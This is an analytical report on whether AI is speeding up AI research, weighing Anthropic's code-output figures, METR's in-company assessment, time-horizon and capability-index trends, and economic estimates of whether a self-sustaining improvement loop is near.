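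Anthropic treats an AI-driven doubling of its pace as an important safety threshold. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a safety report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic said it was "well short" of a sustained doubling and that most of the acceleration was in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa's simple model gives a speedup of 1.62 at the code output of early 2026, which was 5.8 times the old level. This is compatible with the system card, although Anthropic probably had a lower number in mind.

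Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its public risk report, judged research to be significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. By August the company was less confident in this judgement than before, partly because its models were reaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding 2 "seems plausible". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

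The difference matters because a small change in an uncertain estimate can determine whether a threshold counts as crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

### METR's assessment inside the company

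METR published that review together with its more direct study of Anthropic's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

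METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

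This measure is based on finished models, so it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's code is wordy or its staff are overconfident. But the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

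Faster progress could also have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but METR's baseline already included some help from AI, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

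Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could interpret it in several ways. METR's estimate agrees with the calculation from code, which is encouraging, but neither is precise enough for a close match to mean much.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, which may be its most important finding for the feedback loop. This counts against the view that human review or a shortage of chips had already used up the benefits of faster coding at Anthropic. It is not evidence that the loop will sustain itself, since a bottleneck can be hard to see until a company reaches it.

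In December, Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss, another measure that doesn't depend on counting staff's work, is how poorly a model predicts text after its main training run. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. Loss can reveal progress in pretraining that a benchmark misses, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company's progress in the skills most useful for AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while its loss fell at the usual rate.

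### Can the 45-fold figure be read the same way?

If code per engineer has risen 45-fold, Kwa's simple model gives an uplift of √45, or 6.7, and an R&D speedup of 2.85, which would put Anthropic well past its threshold. But this calculation is much less reliable than the one for an eightfold rise, because 45 is far from the value at which substitutability doesn't affect the result.

| σ | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code | How much faster coding must be in the 45-fold case | R&D speedup in the 45-fold case |
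|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 times | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 times | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 times | 4.0 |

The same range of assumptions that changed the uplift by 6% now changes it by more than a factor of three. The lowest estimate still gives an R&D speedup of about 2, but it requires researchers to write code 550 times as fast as in 2024 and spend only 4% of their time on it. A more natural explanation is that much of the new code is worth very little.

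The sudden increase is another reason for caution. Output per engineer rose by a factor of 1.4 from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by a factor of at least 5.6 in a single quarter. New models or larger teams of agents may have caused a real jump. The filing may also include code that the earlier series left out, since it refers to "contributed" code, whereas the earlier series counted merged code. Anthropic could settle this by recalculating both quarters with the same definition.

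Kwa's argument against wordiness as an explanation is of limited use here. Claude was already writing over 80% of the merged code in May, so the switch from human to AI code can't explain a further fivefold rise. But if engineers now mostly direct agents and review the results, they may have stopped noticing how much code the agents add. Agents may also rewrite the same files several times, which adds to the total each time without producing more working software.

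METR's estimate offers a rough check on how much of the code was useful. Under Kwa's formulas, AI alone would make R&D about 1.7 times as fast if it gave researchers an uplift of about 2.7, which corresponds to about seven times as much useful code. The rest of the 45-fold increase could be wordy or barely useful code. It could also be work that had not yet improved the models METR examined, which came largely from research done before the jump in code. If the extra code was valuable, Anthropic's models should improve noticeably faster over the following months.

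## Trends in AI capability and algorithmic efficiency

If AI is speeding up AI research, new models should be improving faster than they used to. Testing the models can show whether they are, without counting code or guessing what researchers would have done without AI. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have both risen faster since 2024. But the acceleration began before coding agents were good enough to help much, so AI's contribution can't fully explain it.

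### The time-horizon series

METR published its first series of measurements in March 2025. It found that the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

By January 2026, the time horizons of models released since 2023 had a doubling time of a little over four months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. By then, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

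The doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months cover different periods and different tasks, so they are not clear evidence of a steady acceleration. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives doubling times for several starting dates on both the old and the new tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
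| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth is faster for later starting dates on both sets of tasks, which is good evidence that it sped up around 2024. The evidence for a further speedup in 2026 is much weaker. January's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 was already 89 days (2.9 months), shorter than November's 3.6 months.

### What changes when the tasks change

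For the January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This more than doubled the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models hadn't changed, but the estimated trend since 2023 became about 20% faster because the older models' time horizons fell and the newer models' rose.

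METR had to change the tasks again because its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Joining the old and new series could be badly misleading because the new tasks are harder. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, so comparing it with the November figure of 27 hours would suggest a sharp slowdown, to less than one doubling in about seven months. A fair comparison needs both models to attempt the same tasks. For the January update, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the revised tasks.

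The human times are also uncertain. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in these times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though any reduction from zero to 60% remains possible.

These errors seem to matter much less for the trend than for individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length. For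 example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical professional, and so underestimate recent growth. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

The same proportional increase in human task time also doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

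This probably exaggerates the acceleration of 2024. Horizons rose from about six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but much of that tenfold rise was across the range where each doubling takes a smaller improvement. Horizons kept doubling quickly beyond that range, even though each doubling required a bigger improvement, so progress during 2025 may have been more impressive than the doubling times suggest.

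### The ECI trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human task times, so it provides a partly independent check. Its trend, in points per year, is the slope of a straight line fitted to models' scores by release date.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a single straight line adequately described the trend in AI capabilities. It fitted eight curves to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the next six months. A pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

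The same was true of METR's time horizon and of an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics tests. But several curves that keep bending upwards did almost as well. The data up to April 2026 therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it settled at a faster pace or was still accelerating.

### Eight months of progress in two

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its own version of the index and fitted a line with a bend in it, but the result depends heavily on where the bend is placed.

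| Model at the bend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The claim that two months brought more than eight months of progress is based on a pace 4.3 times the old one, which gives 8.6 months. The jump appears smaller in the scores themselves. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old pace. The fitted line may give a higher figure because it passes below Opus 4.6's actual score.

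If the trend bends at Opus 4.6, the new slope depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. It came two months after Opus 4.6 and scored eight points higher, a pace of 48 points a year, or about three times the old pace. If it had scored three points lower, the new pace would be 30 points a year, or 1.9 times the old one. If Anthropic had announced it a month later with the same score, the ratio would be about 2. Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic introduced Opus 4.7, which was back on the older trend.

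With another half-year of models to assess, METR found in October that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which agrees with the more cautious of its two estimates from April. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that scores jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the same pace as before. This is much harder to argue if one includes the unreleased models that METR saw.

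### Why the two versions of the index differ

Epoch AI's index covers models from many companies, while Anthropic's version follows its own models and includes internal tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version gives more weight to coding and work by agents, and that top scores on Epoch AI's depend more on mathematics. If so, Anthropic's version is probably better for detecting a feedback loop, and Epoch AI's for showing how widely the gains have spread.

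Todd also reports that outsiders placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend in Epoch AI's index, which would suggest that the jump was specific to Anthropic's tests. But a reader pointed out that this score was Anthropic's own, converted to Epoch AI's scale, and so not a second measurement.

Anthropic's scale may also contain a mistake. Todd was told that Anthropic had set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the original, to 130, which would make Anthropic's scores too high. This doesn't affect the size of the acceleration, because shifting or stretching the scale changes the slopes before and after the bend by the same proportion.

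### How fast algorithms are improving

Better algorithms or more computing power can raise a model's score, so neither series measures algorithmic efficiency directly. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had been falling about threefold a year. Later estimates include 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

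These estimates differ partly because they measure different capabilities. A measure based on matching GPT-2 at predicting text leaves out everything models learn after pretraining, including most of what makes them useful coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller measure would include these skills.

Algorithmic efficiency is estimated as the improvement left over after accounting for training compute, so the estimates also depend on how much compute each model used. Suppose a company's new model improves on its last by as much as 12 times the training compute would have achieved with the old algorithms. If the company used four times the compute, its algorithms became three times as efficient, but if it used six times the compute, they became only twice as efficient.

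Outsiders can often estimate the compute figure only roughly. Todd, for example, infers that Mythos Preview is about five times as large because its price is about five times higher. Prices also depend on what customers will pay, so this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. In an average over seven years, a twofold error at one end changes the yearly rate by only about 10%. Over a single year, the same error doubles or halves the rate. The long-run average is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of recent acceleration, which is needed to detect the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

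### Was it more computing power?

Growth in computing power would make the index accelerate only if that growth sped up. METR, which had seen Anthropic's own figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration there.

If we consider only the jump at Mythos Preview, an unusually large training run is a better explanation. In the spring, Todd thought this and a fluke were the two most plausible explanations. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and may just have been catching up. The return to trend with Opus 4.7, a model from a smaller, cheaper class, fits the large-run explanation. But a single large run only brings future progress forward, so the models after it should have improved more slowly for a while. According to METR's data, Anthropic's fast pace continued until October.

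Money can also speed up progress by paying for more experiments or researchers. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, and both probably contributed.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. To train it, OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning, or practice on problems with checkable answers. Around the same time, companies began giving models more computing power to work out each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, but together they are the best explanation for the first acceleration.

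AI-assisted research is a poor explanation for the speedup in AI progress in 2024. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer produced was still flat that year, and Claude could only suggest code until 2025, so coding agents weren't the cause.

Reinforcement learning might speed up progress only temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of all computing power. If reinforcement learning's share starts at 1%, a company can increase the computing power used for it at most a hundredfold by moving chips from other work. After that, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

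The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026, when the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The time horizon also hadn't sped up as Anthropic's index had. If its pace had also nearly doubled since October 2025, its recent doubling time might be about a month and a half. An average over several years and many companies' models could hide such a change, but the time horizon so far gives little support for a second acceleration.

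### Was it training for the tests?

The skills that have improved fastest are mostly ones that companies train for. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the scores best. In WeirdML, models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work.

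Progress on WeirdML has still been fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into task lengths and finds that these lengths doubled every 4.8 months, from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in pace.

Judgement is harder to train because a company can't automatically check whether an answer is right. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is one of the likely bottlenecks to AI speeding up its own development. These results show how capable models were in November, not how fast they were improving, but Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on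 tasks that are hard to score.

AI also seems to perform worse on work inside AI companies than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because real research tasks are messier than METR's and the extrapolations aren't METR's own measurements. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which matters more than the gap for judging whether AI speeds up its own development.

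Evidence from discoveries outside the benchmarks is mixed. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in pace around January 2026. By August, people were finding security flaws in software much faster, and new mathematical results were appearing somewhat faster. The discovery of optimisations, which is the closest of the three to improving AI algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically. METR counted only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reason to keep their best optimisations secret. The finding on mathematics came before OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October.

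Training for the tests probably explains why the acceleration is so uneven. The gains can still help AI research, because much of it is coding and optimisation with results that are easy to check.

### Was it AI's own help?

The loop could account for the second acceleration, since by late 2025 coding agents were doing much more of the work. But it probably doesn't explain Mythos Preview. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them much. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in the spring that AI had raised labour productivity at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. Todd calculates that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

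By October, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration then under way. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause are among the redacted parts of its report. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Outsiders can at least check how much help AI would have to give. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, better algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. For example, if algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast:

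0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times. The increase would need to be higher after several months of fast progress, because researchers would have used up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current uplift is about tenfold.

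Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits. But Kwa's central estimate, based on code from mid-2026, was only 2.5. By Cotra's reasoning, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast if algorithms used to provide half of that progress, and 1.4 times as fast if they provided two thirds. Either AI's help has grown enormously since then, or it caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The 45-fold rise in code could be a sign that AI's help has grown, though much of that code may be worth little.

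On the public evidence, reinforcement learning and reasoning models probably caused most of the speedup that began in 2024, and AI's help has probably contributed a growing share since late 2025. METR's 80% may be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Davidson agrees that part of the recent speedup came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than from a rise in research effort.

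### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The study surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, on the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

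The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. For progress to count as three times as fast, effective compute had to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown 12-fold a year, or by a factor of about three million over the six years, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year to match that in two years.

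The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up, and considered faster growth in physical computing power unlikely.

METR also asked how certain test results would change these estimates. Assuming AI beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. The two groups' disagreement about acceleration was therefore mostly about whether AI would get that good. Assuming success on day-long research tasks made little difference, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027. The medians could easily have been quite different, because so few people took part and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

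The evidence from 2026 has changed some individual forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Davidson now expects AI research to be fully automated considerably sooner. He has also raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating, but this change was smaller.

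The pilot's forecasts now look too low as well. If progress doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's then sped up by a further factor of 1.9 from October 2025, Anthropic's would have reached 3.8 times the original pace. Its average pace from October 2024 to October 2026 would be about 2.9 times the original, almost the threefold acceleration the study asked about. This assumes that each point on the index always takes the same multiple of effective compute. The study's definition is also stricter in one respect, because it relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge models by their economic value. Gains concentrated in coding and mathematics would count for less under that definition than on Anthropic's index.

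## Estimates of how strong the loop is

AI progress can keep speeding up by itself only if three terms multiply to more than one: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use rough numbers for two of them and calculate how large the third would need to be. They conclude that the loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but some plausible changes to their inputs reverse that conclusion.

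### A threshold of 15% per point

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have AI companies' staff and the chips they use for experiments. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of these research inputs gives returns to research of about ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

To estimate how much capability responds to efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help exactly as much as more training compute does. Among the models Epoch AI has scored, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They define capability as e to the power of the ECI score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.72. With this definition, the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is 6.5.

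The response of research effort to capability then has to be more than:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154

Gaining one ECI point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With returns of 1, the company then needs about 15% more research effort for each extra point to keep up its pace. If the better model supplies more than that, progress speeds up. Compounding makes the threshold nearer 17%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

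Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, would therefore have had to raise research effort at Anthropic by 15%.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI did not affect researchers' productivity then and quadruples it now, as Anthropic's staff said in a poll. That gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point. The three terms multiply to 0.56, slightly below the 0.6 of Company X, where each doubling of efficiency took longer than the last.

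Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. Also, the poll asked about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores four points more than Opus 4.8, for example, the response falls to 7% per point.

All this assumes a fixed stock of chips. When the condition also includes money, the effect of extra revenue and investment is added to the 0.56, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds one, so this effect would have to be more than 0.44. Nobody has a good estimate of this effect, because it is unclear how much more investors would provide for a given gain in capability.

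### Changing the inputs

Only the top row of the table comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The others rerun their formula with different inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Response needed per ECI point | Estimated response | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
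| Research inputs only double every year | 10% | 9% | 0.89 |
| Research inputs quadruple every year | 19% | 9% | 0.45 |
| AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive | 15% | 6% | 0.37 |
| Labour counts for 55% of research effort | 15% | 5% | 0.31 |
| Tenfold efficiency growth, 2.5-fold uplift and 55% labour | 7% | 3% | 0.43 |

Tenfold growth in efficiency is the only change here that puts the loop above the threshold by itself. We can't dismiss that figure, because it is one of the published estimates for the whole process of building a model, including the training after pretraining.

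But tenfold annual growth in efficiency fits badly with an elasticity of 6.5. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also grew tenfold, the two would have added about 25 ECI points a year, but Anthropic's models gained only about 15.5 a year before late 2025. Threefold growth in efficiency predicts a much closer figure, about 17 points. If efficiency did grow tenfold, each doubling of it must have added fewer points than the formula assumes. Fitting the elasticity to the 15.5 points gives about 4.1, which puts the threshold back up to 12% and the product at 0.74. This check is crude, since Anthropic uses its own version of the index and its training compute may not have grown at the industry's rate.

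The estimate of threefold growth is also uncertain. According to Tadepalli, it comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and the time it took for the required computing power to halve could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That range alone puts the threshold between 9% and 29%.

The staff figures also come mostly from after 2022, when AI companies were hiring unusually fast, while the efficiency estimate covers the decade before. If research inputs only doubled each year over that decade, the returns to research were about 1.6 and the loop is just short of the threshold.

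An error in the other direction is also possible, because Cunningham and colleagues leave out the computing power that runs coding agents for research. They have no figure for its share of spending and assume it is still small. If this computing power made up 5% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, research effort would grow about 3.6-fold and the threshold would rise to 18%.

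The 55% weight for labour comes from Kwa, who used it to convert researcher uplift into R&D speedup. It lowers the estimated response because the staff poll was about people's output, and better models don't give a company more chips. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point but don't adjust the 9% for it. An adjustment of this kind seems right, though the exact weight is uncertain, and it makes their conclusion more likely to hold.

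### A rising response

An average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. The average would be 9% per point, but over the last six points it would be 15%, at the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data to check this with, because uplift studies don't report how much more capable the newer models were.

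Anthropic's code counts allow a very crude estimate of the loop's strength. In Kwa's simple model, the researcher uplift is the square root of the increase in code. A second assumption is that Anthropic's models gained 15.5 points a year until late 2025 and 28.8 points a year after that, as in the more cautious of the company's two trend lines.

| Period | Rise in uplift | ECI points gained | Response per point |
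|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 1 to 1.6 | 21 | 2% |
| Late 2025 to spring 2026 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 14 | 4% |
| Spring to summer 2026 | 2.8 to 6.7 | 7 | 12% |

The last row relies on the 45-fold rise in code, much of which may be worth little. If half of the code from that quarter were worthless, the response would fall to 7%. All three figures would also be lower if labour is only part of research effort. But the increase from 2% to 4% doesn't depend on the 45-fold count, and it supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that the response has been growing. If it has, the 9% average is a poor guide to how close the loop is to the threshold now.

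### Estimating the response from spending

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate how much research effort responds to capability. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, an input's share of the budget shows how much research effort depends on it. For example, if 10% of spending goes on running AI researchers, 1% more AI labour should add about 0.1% to research effort.

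The estimate also depends on how much extra AI labour a better model provides. Older research on the trade-off between training a larger model and running a smaller one for longer implies that one more ECI point adds about as much AI labour as running 16% to 35% more copies. For a company that spends 10% of its research budget on running AI researchers, the response is only 1.5% to 3% per point.

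Reaching the 15% threshold would take a share of about half at the upper end of that range and more than 100%, which is impossible, at the lower end. Taken at face value, this is stronger evidence against a self-sustaining loop than the 9% figure is.

It wouldn't be wise to rely on it for any current company, though.

The figures for the trade-off date from 2023 and combine two studies that used different tasks and models. No AI company publishes what share of its research budget it spends on running agents. A better model may also do things that no number of copies of a weaker one could do, in which case this method underestimates the value of a point.

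### Returns to research in other kinds of software

The estimate of 1 for the returns to research is near the low end of the published range. Most other estimates use longer records from particular kinds of software, and measure how many times efficiency doubled each time cumulative research effort doubled.

Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for chess programs and got 0.83. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collect several more of Epoch AI's estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. It is 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need to learn, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later got 1.89 for language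 models.

| Source | Software | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, in Forethought's report | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software as a whole | – | 1–4 |
| Forethought, with a fixed stock of chips | AI software as a whole | – | 0.5–2 |

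Eth and Davidson also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate of 4, which they say to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

Their range of 1 to 4 is higher than most of the estimates they draw on. They argue that those estimates count only cheaper training and miss two other kinds of progress, each of which might double the returns. One is improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools. The other is new abilities, which matter more to users than doing old tasks cheaply. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, and a company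 with a fixed stock of chips would probably make less progress. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they affect the result as much as the data do.

The range from 0.5 to 2 includes very different rates of progress. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes one month. With returns of 2, four doublings take about two and a half months in total, but with returns of 0.5 they take 15 months because each takes twice as long as the one before.

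The counts of research effort all leave out some relevant work, partly because ideas move between fields. Language models rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of a neural network, which came from research on images. A count of papers about language leaves that research out. A count of staff at AI companies leaves out universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the measured growth of effort and so raise the estimated returns.

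Even with high returns, an explosion may not happen when the conventional model predicts. Some ideas depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. The conventional model, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes it, infers an explosion from past growth rates alone. It assumes that any number of researchers can work at once.

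An explosion might still happen with returns below one in software if progress in hardware makes up the difference, as it can in the model by Davidson and colleagues. Davidson has estimated the returns to hardware research at about 7 for computing as a whole and 5 for AI chips, though these estimates may be somewhat too high. The hardware route is also slower.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

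The most recent estimate comes from Tadepalli, whose model requires AI both to get cheaper at its existing research tasks and to take over new ones. The returns to each kind of progress must exceed one.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to cheaper AI mainly from prices. After removing the effect of better hardware, the cost of running freely available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three estimates based on training gives a combined rate of 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. The returns are therefore ln(2.5)/ln(2.4), or 1.07 using unrounded inputs, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

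To account for tasks that AI takes over, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work it couldn't do before. Somewhat less than half of the horizon's growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power. After adjusting for how much the remaining human tasks would slow the rest of the work, Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45, with a range of 0.6 to 8.22.

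That higher figure is more speculative because it depends on the assumptions that AI research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's, and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Choosing a good experiment, for example, may take an expert ten minutes but still be beyond a model with a 27-hour horizon.

Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the returns to cheaper AI fell short of one. The ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

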